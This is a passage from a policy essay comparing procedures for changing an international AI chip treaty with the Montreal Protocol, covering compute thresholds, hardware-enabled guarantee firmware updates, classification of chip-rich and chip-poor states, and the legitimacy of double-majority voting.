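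Voting to lower the training limit to 10²³ operations would be like lowering a limit on CFCs, because states would only be changing a number in a rule they had already accepted. The same is true of lowering the cluster threshold from 16 H100s to 8, which Scher and colleagues think may become necessary. Their draft compares chips with the H100 by speed alone, though they acknowledge that memory matters too. Giving some weight to memory would be like revising a chemical's ozone rating. It would bring some clusters under the rules and release others, even if the threshold stayed at 16 H100s.

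Adding remote disabling to a treaty that only requires owners to register their chips would be more than an adjustment, because its members haven't agreed to let foreigners switch those chips off. Similarly, when the Montreal Protocol's members agreed in 1990 to report data on HCFCs, they didn't commit to limits on them.

| Change to a chip agreement | Closest ozone case | Procedure |
|---|---|---|
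| Lower the training limit from 10²⁴ to 10²³ operations | A lower CFC limit | Adjustment |
| Lower the monitored cluster size from 16 H100s to 8 | A lower CFC limit | Adjustment |
| Count memory as well as speed when comparing chips | A new rating for methyl bromide | Adjustment |
| Update the list of clusters every 30 days, not every 90 | None, as Article 2(9) doesn't cover reporting | Adjustment if the treaty allows it |
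| Limit the use of chips that owners only had to register | The first limits on HCFCs | Amendment |
| Ban a new field of AI research | Adding a chemical | Amendment |
| Let other states disable chips remotely | None | Amendment |

Changing only a number in the rules can still have a large effect. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements, four of which cap training at between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ operations. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, puts the training of OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵. The lowest cap would have banned that training run, while the highest would allow one fifty times larger. A majority that could move the cap anywhere in this range could turn a light restriction into a near-halt.

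A state that joined the ozone treaty at least knew that a CFC limit couldn't go below zero, and that zero was the treaty's aim. A training limit of zero would ban AI development altogether, which few governments would knowingly accept. Raising the limit also carries a risk because, as Finke points out, a high enough limit on computing amounts to ending the agreement. A chip treaty could reduce both risks by setting a floor and a ceiling for the limit, such as 10²³ and 10²⁶ operations. The parties could adjust the limit within that range but would need an amendment to move it outside the range.

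### A software fix that changes what chips allow

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) says that the guarantee processor, the device that would check and control each accelerator's work, has to run general-purpose code. Governments could therefore change the rules without replacing the chips, and a single signed update could correct a mistake, move a limit or add a power to shut the chip down.

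Suppose that chips block training runs above 10²⁴ operations, and a developer discovers that they lose count when it pauses a run and restarts it on another cluster. Engineers release an update that closes the gap, and the developer's next run, which would have worked a week earlier, fails. Whether this needs a vote depends on what the treaty already prohibits:

- If the limit covers all the computation that goes into a model, however the developer divides it, the update only makes the chips enforce the existing rule. It is maintenance and needs no vote.
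- If the treaty doesn't explain how to count divided runs, the parties have to decide, and their decision changes what the limit allows. This is close to revising a rating, so it should be an adjustment.
- If the fix works by making chips inspect the training data, it adds a new kind of control and should need an amendment.

The size of a code change is a poor guide to whether it counts as an adjustment, since a few lines could add a remote off-switch, so somebody has to compare the code with the treaty. Petrie and Aarne want the system to be open source, which would let every state's experts make that comparison. They also suggest that different types of update could need different approvers. A chip could then accept maintenance signed by a technical body but require proof of a double majority for a new limit. However, the chip can't determine which type an update is, so people have to label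 it, and a majority might be tempted to label a new control as a fix.

An objecting state therefore needs a way to challenge the label, but a security fix can't wait for the outcome. Publishing the fix six months in advance, as Article 2(9) would require, would show everyone how to exploit the flaw it corrects. The treaty could let engineers install such fixes at once, allow any state to demand a review afterwards, and require the engineers to withdraw any fix that should have gone to a vote.

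Petrie and Aarne also mention that an update could change the rules for accepting later updates. Such a change should always need an amendment. Otherwise a majority that won one vote could use it to remove the other side's protection in all later votes.

Amendments would also be awkward for chips because an ozone amendment binds only the states that ratify it. Chips in states that had refused a new control would need firmware without it, and each chip would need the right firmware for the rules that applied to it, even after its owner sold or moved it. Belfield describes how to check a chip's rough location by sending it a coded challenge and timing the reply. A treaty could also copy the ozone trade rules and stop chip exports to states that rejected an amendment, though this would put heavy pressure on states that buy all their chips abroad.

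### When a lower threshold reaches consumer chips

The draft by Scher and colleagues covers hardware designed for other purposes if people could use it effectively for AI. Few individuals could currently break the rule on clusters, since 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in mid-2025. But gaming graphics cards do similar calculations. By the draft's measure, Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card from 2022, has about a third of an H100's speed, so about 48 of them equal 16 H100s. If the parties lowered the threshold to one H100, four of these cards would exceed it, and a single card would exceed a threshold of a quarter of an H100.

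If any change to an existing number counts as an adjustment, all of these steps qualify, even the last, which would require gamers to keep their computers in monitored facilities. The ozone treaty partly supports this reading, because its parties can adjust the limit on a listed chemical no matter who uses it. But the argument from advance consent holds only if states can foresee what a majority might require of them. A government that agreed to inspections of its data centres could hardly have expected inspections of private homes, so the last step should need an amendment.

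A treaty could settle beforehand which changes count as adjustments by listing data-centre accelerators and consumer chips separately, as the Protocol lists groups of chemicals, and allowing adjustments only to the limits within each list. Chips are harder to classify than chemicals because "consumer chip" is partly a marketing label, whereas a CFC is a particular molecule. A company could sell much the same chip under either name, so the lists would have to rely on physical features, such as the very fast connections between chips that large training runs need and games don't.

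*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), the third part of the study for ARIA, says governments could probably exempt consumer chips altogether. Intelligence agencies would notice anyone who bought enough of them to train a powerful model. Small users might still do harm with them, but restricting new sales wouldn't remove the millions already in use, which governments could not realistically recall.

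They also point out that a firmware update can't make a country with its own factories put guarantee processors in new chips. They therefore expect states to keep renegotiating the threshold above which chips must have one. An adjustment could lower that threshold and legally bind every party, but governments would have to carry it out, as with a CFC limit.

### How three proposals would change their rules

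In the basic design by Aarne and Petrie, every approver has to sign a change. The approvers would be major states or blocs, and the manufacturer would build their digital keys into each chip. Updates would expire monthly at first, while engineers are still finding bugs, and about every three months after that. If the approvers can't agree on the next update, some fraction of them, such as a majority, can extend the current one so that the chips don't lock when it expires.

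An ozone limit stays in force when the parties fail to agree on a new one, but in this design the existing rules lapse unless a majority keeps renewing them. Any single approver can block a change, and a large enough group can threaten to stop everyone's chips by refusing to sign an extension. With three approvers, two could use this threat to make demands of the third. Requiring only one signature for an extension would remove the threat, but an approver could then sign a strict new update along with everyone else while secretly extending the old rules for some of its own data centres.

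Aarne and Petrie's remedy for the threat is a fallback ruleset that chips would return to when an update expired. It would always allow small computations, and they compare it to a bill of rights. They think it would be very hard to build into early versions. It would also limit how far a vote could restrict computing, much as zero limited cuts to CFCs, except that some computing would always remain.

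The design doesn't distinguish adjustments from amendments. The approvers hardly need the distinction, since each can veto any change, but the other states do because they have no veto and no right to refuse new kinds of control. The proposal suggests letting a bloc of smaller states act as one approver. It also considers supermajority voting, but its authors expect major states to insist on vetoes.

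The draft by Scher and colleagues separates amendments from technical changes, but an Executive Council controls both. The council starts with two members, the United States and China. A technical body can change the training limits, the cluster size and other definitions, unless either member vetoes the change. Amendments take effect when both members agree. The council must send the text and its reasons to all the other parties, who can recommend their own amendments but can't reject the council's.

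This is much harsher on other states than the ozone procedure, because the council's amendments bind every party, whatever they add. A state that wants to leave must give a year's notice and then remove or disable its large AI clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. Scher and colleagues defend the small council by arguing that it can act quickly and reflects who holds power over AI. They expect that other powerful states might join it.

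They also cite the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has an easier procedure for technical changes than for amendments. A technical change that the convention's executive council recommends takes effect unless a member objects within 90 days, in which case the full conference decides. In 2019 the members used this procedure to add Novichok nerve agents to the list of chemicals under the strictest controls. Adding a chemical this way is easier than adding one to the Montreal Protocol, but it is reasonable because the convention already bans the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon, so listing one mostly extends the duties to declare it and allow inspections.

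The superintelligence draft contains a similarly broad ban, on anything that "materially advances" towards superintelligence. Adding a field of research to the restricted list could therefore be defended as only spelling out what states had already accepted. That defense is weaker here than for chemical weapons, because people disagree more about which research leads to superintelligence than about what a chemical weapon is. States also know less about what they are accepting when the original ban is broader.

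Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, under which members would export large quantities of the most advanced chips only to countries that met standards checked by a new international agency. It would grow in four phases:

1. Members give every advanced chip an identity number and record its owner.
2. They trace each chip's movements and audit suppliers at random.
3. They require security features on the chip, which might include location checks or a way to disable it remotely.
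4. They withhold chips from countries that stay outside the agency.

Members could bring in technical experts to revise the security features, but the proposal has no voting rule and no procedure for amendments. By the ozone treaty's standard, each phase after the first would need a new ratification because it adds a new kind of control. The founders could avoid these later ratifications by writing all four phases into the original treaty, with the conditions for starting each one. States would then know what they were accepting, though some that would have accepted a registry alone might refuse to join.

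### How far a fixed threshold drifts in a year

An ozone adjustment normally takes just over a year, because it requires six months' notice and then six months to take effect. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), another draft, would have states review their limit at least once a year to keep up with better algorithms.

MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* cites a 2024 estimate that the computing needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of about three each year. It adds that more recent data point to a much faster trend. If the computing needed falls by a factor of *g* each year, then after *t* years a fixed limit allows models as capable as those that would have needed *g*ᵗ times as much computing at the start. The table shows *g*ᵗ for *g* = 3 and, as an example of a faster trend,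 *g* = 6.

| Time since the parties chose the limit | Threefold yearly gain | Sixfold yearly gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 3 months | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 1 year | 3 | 6 |
| 2 years | 9 | 36 |
| 4 years | 81 | 1,296 |

If a government proposed a limit of 10²⁴ operations and that was right at the time, a year later the same limit would allow what 3 × 10²⁴ or 6 × 10²⁴ operations would have allowed before. The parties could plan for this by adopting a schedule of falling limits instead of a single limit, as the parties to the Montreal Protocol did for CFCs. If the schedule assumed a threefold yearly gain and the true gain was sixfold, the limit would be off by a factor of two after a year instead of six, and adjustments would only have to correct the forecast.

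The drift might also be slower under a treaty like the one Scher and colleagues propose, because it would ban research into more efficient training. Without such a ban, lowering the limit would work for only a few years. If training became three times more efficient each year, the parties would have to lower a limit of 10²⁴ operations to 10²² in a little over four years to hold capability constant. With a sixfold yearly gain, they would have to do so in about two and a half years. A cluster of 16 H100s, the largest that could go unmonitored under the draft, needs about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations but only a week to perform 10²². The parties would then have to lower the cluster size as well, which would bring them closer to regulating gaming cards.

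Aarne and Petrie doubt that limits need to fall. They argue that more efficient methods help the largest developers too, so whoever has the most computing power will probably keep the most capable models and can use them to build defences. They think it's enough to regulate whichever models are most advanced at the time. Belfield likewise expects the threshold of 10²⁶ operations in existing regulations to rise, so that it covers only a few leading models.

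This argument is more convincing for cyberattacks, where a better model can find and fix the flaws that a weaker one exploits, than for biological weapons, where defences such as vaccines take time to make and distribute. Before agreeing on a voting procedure, states would have to decide whether limits should follow the frontier, in which case most adjustments will loosen them, or whether some capabilities remain dangerous however good the defences, in which case most will tighten them. The ozone treaty gives little guidance on frequent loosening, since its parties have loosened its limits only slightly.

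### Shorter periods and emergency changes

Article 2(9) lets the parties choose when an adjustment takes effect, so only the six months' notice before the meeting is fixed. A chip treaty could require one month's notice and add each new limit in the next quarterly update. This would take about four months, and in that time a fixed limit would fall out of date by a factor of 1.4 if the yearly gain is threefold, or 1.8 if it is sixfold.

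Companies that made CFCs needed time to build new factories, whereas firmware updates can be installed automatically. But AI developers would also need time to adapt because they plan their largest training runs well ahead, and the treaty would need a rule for runs already under way. Parliaments would have only a month to tell their governments how to vote.

Faster adjustments also weaken the right to withdraw. Finke recommends four months' notice for withdrawal, partly because the fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build. With that notice period, a state that lost a vote could leave well before a change on the Montreal Protocol's timetable took effect. If the change took effect three months after the vote, the state would have to obey it for at least a month. Under the twelve months' notice in the superintelligence draft, the state would have to obey it for at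 least nine months.

That draft also gives the head of its technical body an emergency power to immediately change the training limits, the cluster size or the boundaries of banned research if waiting would pose a security risk. After thirty days, the change would need the Executive Council's approval to continue. The power would be useful after a sudden discovery, such as a published method that cut the cost of training tenfold. Ordinary drift wouldn't justify using it, because drift moves a limit by only 10% to 20% in a month.

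A mistaken emergency limit would delay some training runs by a month. Failing to act might let someone train and release a dangerous model, and nobody could undo the release. This is a fair argument for a temporary power to tighten limits, but not for a power to loosen them, which the draft's wording also seems to allow. The argument is weaker for bans on new fields of research, which resemble amendments. The draft also leaves unclear whether a council member could use its veto before the thirty days ended.

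The expiring updates that Aarne and Petrie describe would suit emergency powers. An emergency rule could expire after thirty days, and the chips would then return to the previous limit unless the parties had voted to keep the new one. The treaty would also have to stop the official from reissuing the same rule every month.

### Who would assess the evidence

The ozone treaty's expert assessments can be four years apart, which would be far too long for chips. Even on the slower estimate, a fixed training limit would be off by a factor of 81 after four years, so chip rules would need an assessment at least once a year.

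Two international groups already publish general assessments of AI. The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026, with the United States voting against. The panel must summarise the evidence on non-military AI every year without prescribing policy. The International AI Safety Report, led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, grew out of the 2023 AI summit in Britain. Its second full edition came out in February 2026, and shorter updates appear between editions. It also contains no policy recommendations. Belfield expected some of this work to move to the UN.

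The UN panel can more credibly address every state that might vote, but American opposition would be a serious weakness in a chip agreement. The Safety Report focuses more on dangerous capabilities. Neither has a mandate to measure how capable a model trained with, say, 10²³ operations has become, which is what the parties would most need to know before a vote.

The superintelligence draft would have its technical body test models from monitored training runs and use the results to propose new limits. The tests would be direct measurements, but the same body would produce the evidence and propose the limits, and its head would answer to the Executive Council. Other governments might see only a summary of the results, which would make it hard for them to challenge a limit. An independent panel should therefore be able to see the full tests.

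An AI panel could report how far a threshold had drifted, but choosing a safe level would still involve a good deal of guesswork. MIRI acknowledges that nobody knows how much computing it would take to create superintelligence. Researchers can predict how a model's average error in predicting text falls as they add computing, but only if the algorithms and data quality stay the same, and that error is only a rough guide to what the model can do. Ozone scientists, by contrast, could measure how fast chlorine destroyed ozone and estimate what a given cut in CFCs would achieve.

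Finke considers what states should ask a council of experts. They could ask how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe over the next 25 years, with and without the agreement, but narrower questions are safer. Governments might disagree with the experts about which risks matter most or how cautious to be, and might refuse to join a treaty that let the experts decide. For adjustments, a suitable question would be how many computing operations developers now need to match a particular older model on agreed tests. The parties could compare the answer with the previous year's and change the limit accordingly.

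Companies would have reasons to influence the panel's estimate. A developer that wanted a high limit could lead the panel to underestimate the drift by keeping its most efficient methods secret. The panel would therefore need evidence from inside the monitored facilities as well as published research.

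## Which states are chip-rich and which are chip-poor

A double majority needs two groups, so a chip treaty would have to sort its members into chip-rich and chip-poor states. The United States, Taiwan and the Netherlands are rich in chips in quite different ways, and the choice of which ways count can decide whether a proposal passes. The Montreal Protocol's parties faced a simpler version of this problem, but some countries still didn't fit the groups they used.

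### How the ozone treaty draws its line

Under the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), a developing country could qualify for Article 5 status if its yearly consumption of the original CFCs and halons was below 0.3 kilograms per person, either when it joined or later, before 1 January 1999, so one low year was enough. To keep that status, it has to stay within that limit and within 0.2 kilograms per person for the other CFCs and solvents that the parties added in 1990.

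The Protocol doesn't define a developing country, so the parties settle doubtful cases by ordinary decisions. South Africa moved into the Article 5 group in 1997 at its own request. UNEP's *Decision IX/27* notes that two international organisations and every other relevant environmental treaty already treated South Africa as a developing country, and that it had consumed less than 0.3 kilograms per person when it joined. In return, South Africa promised not to go back to chemicals it had already phased out, and not to ask the Multilateral Fund to pay for commitments that developed countries had taken on before the move. It therefore changed its voting group without getting much of the extra time and money that usually come with the change.

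Under UNEP's *Decision VI/5*, from 1994, a developing country without complete data could hold Article 5 status for two years, and for up to two more if it had asked for help. A party could correct its figures for a past year, but the correction couldn't change its classification for that year, so parties had one less reason to revise their figures in their own favor.

At the London meeting in 1990, a delegate from a developing country that hadn't joined the Protocol said the country "fell awkwardly" between the two groups because of its consumption per head. UNEP recorded the complaint without naming the country. If the country joined, it would face the same deadlines as the United States, and it could get the ten extra years only by first cutting its consumption below 0.3 kilograms per head.

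The parties have almost entirely stopped using CFCs, so the consumption test no longer separates them. The Article 5 group mostly reflects where countries stood in the 1990s. A US regulation on FindLaw lists Bahrain and Brunei, both rich oil and gas producers, as Article 5 parties in 2014. South Korea and Saudi Arabia are also in the group. The United States proposed moving China out of it in 2023, but China is still a member. If a chip treaty reused the ozone groups, China and South Korea would vote in the chip-poor group with India.

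### Five ways to be rich in chips

The University of Oxford study *AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025) separates three questions: how much AI computing a country has on its territory, the nationality of the companies that own the data centres, and the nationality of the companies that supply the accelerators. A chip treaty would also have to account for who manufactures the chips and who supplies the chipmaking equipment.

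American companies own most AI chips. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had about a quarter, equivalent to around 5 million Nvidia H100s, while all Chinese companies together had just over 5%, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). The Chinese figure excludes smuggled chips, which Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates were equivalent to 660,000 H100s through 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Including the 660,000 would raise China's share to roughly 8% to 10%.

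Chip owners and users are often different companies. OpenAI and Anthropic rented nearly all of their computing in early 2026, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* attributes that computing to the cloud companies they rented from. Chinese companies also rent computing abroad, a practice the American rule of November 2026 restricts.

The United States also hosts most of the chips. Epoch estimates that 72% of AI computing capacity since 2022 has ended up there and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reported 75% and 15%, based on an earlier dataset of 500 systems. The two estimates cover different machines, so China's share hasn't necessarily fallen.

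Counting cloud regions (clusters of connected data centres) puts China almost level with the United States, though China hosts about a seventh as much capacity. The Oxford study found 132 regions with accelerators in 33 countries, with 26 in the United States, 22 in China and 27 in the European Union, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*. The OECD, which publishes similar counts, warns that they show where a chip is available but not how many there are. A treaty that sorted its members by number of sites would count a small cluster the same as a huge one.

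The country that hosts a data centre may not control it. American companies run 87 of the 132 regions, according to The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded from global AI*, so at least 61 are outside the United States. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) examined 775 existing or planned data-centre projects outside the United States. American companies operated 18% of the projects, but these made up 48% of the total investment. Richardson and colleagues couldn't identify an operator for another 36% of the investment, so the true American share may be higher. International law lets both the host government and the operator's home government claim authority over a data centre. A treaty would need to specify whether to count it for the host country, the operator's home country or both.

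The United States has an even larger lead in chip design. American chipmakers supply over 95% of the world's accelerators, and only the United States and China have domestic suppliers, according to a summary of the Oxford findings in Voronoi's *The World's AI Compute Hubs*. Epoch expects China's Huawei to produce less than 4% as much computing capacity as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1% by 2028 if it can't buy foreign memory.

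Taiwan leads in manufacturing. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) says that almost all AI computing power comes from chips made by a single Taiwanese foundry, TSMC, which manufactures other companies' designs. South Korean companies make most of the high-speed memory that accelerators need.

Trade figures would be a poor way to identify which states make chips. South Korea imports more chips from the United States than it exports there, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work?* (2025). Hong Kong has 11% of the world's exports of AI-related goods, nearly as much as Taiwan's 12%, according to figures from the insurer Allianz Trade, reported in Insurance Business' *US AI imports surge, report finds*. Most of Hong Kong's share is probably goods passing through.

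The Netherlands matters because of ASML, the only supplier of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips (MacroPolo, *AI Chips Supply Chain Map*). But ASML depends on its own suppliers, including the German company Zeiss for mirrors, so it isn't obvious how far down the supply chain an equipment test should reach. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the AI supply chain into 137 elements. Swiss companies supply nine of them, but only one of the 137 takes place in Switzerland. Vietnamese companies supply one, while four take place in Vietnam. If the list of elements is long enough, many states could call themselves chip-rich.

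### Where seven cases fall

The table gives a rough rating of each state or region on the five tests, with its group under the ozone treaty for comparison.

| | Owns | Hosts | Designs | Makes | Supplies equipment | Ozone group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Over 70% | About 72% | Leads | Some | Strong | Non-Article 5 |
| China | Just over 5% | About 10% | Distant second | Some | Some | Article 5 |
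| Taiwan | Little | Some | Little | Leads | Little | Not a party |
| Netherlands | Little | Some | Little | Little | Sole supplier of key machines | Non-Article 5 |
| South Korea | Some | Some | Some | Strong in memory | Some | Article 5 |
| Gulf states | Some | Some, with large plans | Little | Little | Little | Article 5 |
| India | Little | Some | Little | Little | Little | Article 5 |

Only the United States is clearly chip-rich on nearly every test. If it were the only member of the chip-rich group, the double-majority rule would give it a veto. China ranks second in owning and hosting chips, but is far behind.

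The Gulf states would count as chip-rich mainly because they host data centres. American companies operate many of the data centres in parts of the Middle East, so a treaty that counted chips by the operator's nationality would credit much of that capacity to the United States. Even a data centre with a local operator normally runs on American technology. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, from the American think tank CNAS, argues that building a locally operated data centre only moves a country's dependence to another part of the American supply chain. A Gulf state could therefore vote as a chip-rich state while the United States decided whether that state got more chips.

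India is chip-poor today by most measures, but TechRepublic's *Global Divide* reports that it subsidises AI infrastructure. Richardson and colleagues list India among the countries with over $10 billion of existing or planned data-centre projects that have no identifiable American or Chinese operator. If states were classed as chip-rich by how much computing capacity they host, India could cross the threshold within a few years.

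Taiwan might not get a vote, because it isn't a member of the United Nations and most governments don't recognise it as a state. The official record of the London meeting doesn't list Taiwan among the parties or the other states present. Taiwan's Industrial Technology Research Institute, which helped found TSMC three years earlier, attended as an organisation.

The Protocol lets its parties trade with a non-party state if they find that it fully complies with the controls. A similar clause could allow trade in Taiwan's chips to continue, but Taiwan would have to follow rules on which it had no vote, and China would probably object if the clause called Taiwan a state. The World Trade Organization is a better precedent because it admits separate customs territories, and Taiwan joined as one in 2002. Without a similar arrangement, a voting group of chipmakers would exclude Taiwan, the most important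 of them.

### Why a limit per head works badly for chips

A chip treaty could copy the ozone test and measure accelerators per person. If Google's 5 million H100-equivalents were a quarter of the world's total at the end of 2025, the total was about 20 million. With 72% of that, the United States would have about 42 per thousand people. China, with 10%, would have 1.4 per thousand, below the world average of about 2.4, and would count as chip-poor despite having the second-largest stock. A Gulf state with ten million people and 1% of the world's capacity would have 20 per thousand and count as chip-rich.

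Measuring CFCs per head made sense because people in every country want refrigerators. Measuring chips per head makes less sense for a rule about dangerous AI models, because a model's capability depends partly on the total computing used to train it, regardless of the population of the country that hosts the chips.

A threshold set as a fixed amount of computing power would quickly go out of date. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If a state's stock grew at that rate from a tenth of the threshold, it would cross the threshold in two and a half years, even if its share of the world total hadn't risen. A threshold set as a share of the world total, such as 1%, would stay meaningful for longer.

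### One vote, counted three ways

In a hypothetical 40-member chip treaty that copies the ozone treaty's voting rule, members vote 30 to 10 for a tighter training threshold. The proposal passes the overall test, which requires two-thirds of the votes, rounded up to 27. Whether it is adopted then depends on which members count as chip-rich.

| Chip-rich group | Chip-rich votes, for and against | Chip-poor votes, for and against | Result |
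|---|---|---|---|
| The 4 largest owners | 2 and 2 | 28 and 8 | Fails |
| Owners and 6 makers | 6 and 4 | 24 and 6 | Passes |
| Owners, makers, and 6 equipment suppliers and large hosts | 8 and 8 | 22 and 2 | Fails |

Each government votes the same way in every row. In the first row, two owners block a proposal that three-quarters of the members support, because a tie isn't a majority. The makers mostly favour the proposal, so adding them lets it pass. The equipment suppliers and hosts mostly oppose it, so adding them brings back the tie. If one of the eight chip-rich opponents in the last row fell below the line for large hosts, the proposal would pass 8 to 7.

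Widening the chip-rich group also gives the requirement for a chip-poor majority some effect. When chip-poor members cast 36 or 30 of the 40 votes, the requirement is redundant, as it is for Article 5 parties when every party votes. But when they cast 24, all 16 chip-rich members and 11 chip-poor ones could supply the 27 votes needed to pass a proposal, and the other 13 chip-poor members could still block it.

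Anyone who knew how states planned to vote could therefore pick a definition to get the result they wanted. To prevent this, the treaty could list the members of each group and require an amendment to change the test. If the treaty reclassified states regularly under a fixed test, each vote could use the groups as they stood when the secretariat circulated the proposal. Like the ozone treaty's rule on corrected data, this would stop a state from changing groups after seeing what was at stake.

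### Votes in proportion to computing capacity

The treaty could weight votes by computing capacity instead of dividing states into groups, much as the 1987 ozone rule required an adjustment's supporters to account for half of consumption. But no single country consumed half of the world's CFCs, whereas the United States has about 72% of AI computing capacity. Its vote alone would decide whether a proposal met a threshold of either half or two-thirds of capacity.

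Weighting votes by the square root of capacity would reduce this dominance. Suppose the United States has 72% of the capacity, China has 10% and eighteen other states have 1% each. The square roots are about 8.5, 3.2 and 1, which gives the United States 29% of the votes, China 11% and the other eighteen 61% together. But the formula would also give allies a reason to spread out their chips, since moving a data centre from the United States to a small ally would increase the two countries' combined votes.

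Both formulas need figures that all sides trust. Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat the available data on Chinese computing clusters as lower bounds, because coverage is limited and China's infrastructure is opaque. Trade records also conflict. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch thinks smuggling may explain the gap.

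The unit of measurement would be contentious too. Epoch converts different chips into H100-equivalents by their maximum rated speed, which doesn't fully reflect how useful they are in practice. If the parties also counted memory, they would change how many votes each state had. This otherwise technical adjustment would alter the voting rule, so it should need an amendment.

### What each definition rewards

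Developing countries want Article 5 status for its later deadlines and funding, but in a chip treaty, voting power could make the chip-rich group attractive. That group would be small, so each vote in it would have more influence, and states just below the threshold might try to join. If chip-poor states received funding or cheaper access to computing, some states would try to stay out of the chip-rich group. South Africa's terms show that a treaty can partly separate voting group from benefits, by letting a state change groups without receiving all the benefits of the new one.

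If states were classified by the chips they own, they could change their category by changing how they acquire computing power. Outside investors already own parts of some AI data centres jointly with technology companies, so a Gulf state's sovereign wealth fund could buy a majority stake in a data centre in Texas and claim its chips for that state. A state that preferred to count as chip-poor could rent computing power and own almost no chips.

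Hosting is harder to fake, but using it as the test would give governments a reason to attract the data centres that the treaty is meant to restrain. It might also help with inspection, since a state that wanted credit for its chips would have to show where they were. Weighting votes by capacity has the same advantage but a worse drawback, because a state's influence would rise and fall with the number of accelerators it had. China could gain votes by declaring smuggled chips, but this would also help the United States find the smugglers.

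Few states could quickly become makers, because an advanced chip factory costs tens of billions of dollars and takes years to build. The treaty would still need to set a minimum output for makers, or a government could subsidise a token factory to join the group. More factories would also make new chips harder to count. The group of equipment suppliers changes even more slowly, so disputes about it would be over which products belong on the list.

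Hosting is probably the best starting point for rules about how people use accelerators, because the host government can send inspectors and shut a facility down. But only states that make chips can put guarantee processors into them, because that has to happen at the factory. This is a good reason to include those states in the chip-rich group, even if they own and host very little.

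## Would a double majority be legitimate for chip rules?

The case for using a double majority on AI chips fits into four lines:

1. Chip rules affect both the states that have many accelerators and the states that have few.
2. Neither group should dictate the rules to the other.
3. If every change needs a majority in each group, neither group can dictate to the other.
4. So every state should accept the result, including a state that voted no.

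The first three are roughly right. The fourth doesn't follow from them, because they are about groups and it is about individual states.

### What the premises support

A dangerous model could harm people who never agreed to the risk, and this is a better reason to give chip-poor states a vote than the fact that chip rules affect them. If someone used a model to design a pathogen, the victims could live anywhere. Being affected by a decision doesn't by itself earn a state a vote on it. American interest rates affect borrowers in Kenya, and hardly anyone thinks Kenya should help set them. The risk of harm across borders meets one of the conditions for binding an objector, which is that others would suffer if the objector carried on as before. But it supports a vote only on rules about such dangers, not on how much tax an American data centre pays.

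The second premise describes a complaint that chip-poor states already make. The South Centre, a Geneva organisation of developing countries, said in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) that AI governance "cannot be decided by a handful of large economies alone". The premise applies to chip-rich states too. A state with few chips loses little by voting for strict limits, so the states that would lose the most need a separate say.

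The third premise follows from arithmetic for groups, but not for a single state, which can be outvoted within its own group.

Line 4 would follow if the members of each group gained and lost together, because a group's majority would then protect even the members it outvoted. The ozone treaty came fairly close to this, since a deadline for ending CFCs that was unworkable for Belgium was probably unworkable for the Netherlands too. Chip-rich states have less in common. A limit that a large owner of chips could accept might cost a chipmaker much of its sales.

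Whatever the voting rule, each state would also have to join freely, know the worst that a majority could do to it, and still be able to leave in practice.

### Three votes in one treaty

In the earlier example of a 40-member treaty, the chip-rich group consists of the four largest owners of chips and six chipmaking states, and the other 30 members form the chip-poor group. If everyone votes, a rule needs 27 votes overall, including at least six from the chip-rich group and 16 from the chip-poor group.

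| Situation | Chip-rich, for and against | Chip-poor, for and against | Total for | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The United States and China are outvoted | 8 and 2 | 19 and 11 | 27 | Passes |
| Five chip-rich states refuse | 5 and 5 | 30 and 0 | 35 | Fails |
| 14 chip-poor states refuse | 10 and 0 | 16 and 14 | 26 | Fails |

The two countries that lose the first vote host about 82% of the world's AI computing capacity, and the 27 that win host at most 18%. One could argue that the treaty is meant to let the others outvote these two, because the countries most likely to race each other are also the most likely to endanger everyone else. Both also accepted the voting rule when they joined. I think their complaint would be fairly weak if the vote lowered a training limit within a range they had agreed to and the limit applied equally to every member. It would be much stronger if the vote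 made them hand their best models to the states that voted for it.

One more vote against the rule, from either group, would have defeated it. If all 30 chip-poor states had voted yes, the two would have needed three chip-rich allies to block it. The United States can't count on its many allies among chipmaking states. In February 2026 the UN General Assembly appointed its scientific panel on AI by 117 votes to 2, and only Paraguay sided with the United States, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that American allies in Europe and Asia voted yes, along with China and Russia. The panel only writes reports, so the allies risked little by voting against the United States. The United States would lobby much harder over a binding chip rule,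 and several of those allies depend on it for defence.

The second vote fails with 35 states in favour, because a tie in the chip-rich group isn't a majority. Five states out of 40 is 12.5%, almost the same share that can block an ozone adjustment. Five chipmaking states worried about lost sales could stop a rule even if the United States and China, the two largest chip owners, both voted for it. The separate majority is supposed to protect the states that a rule would burden most, but any five members of the group can use it to block a rule.

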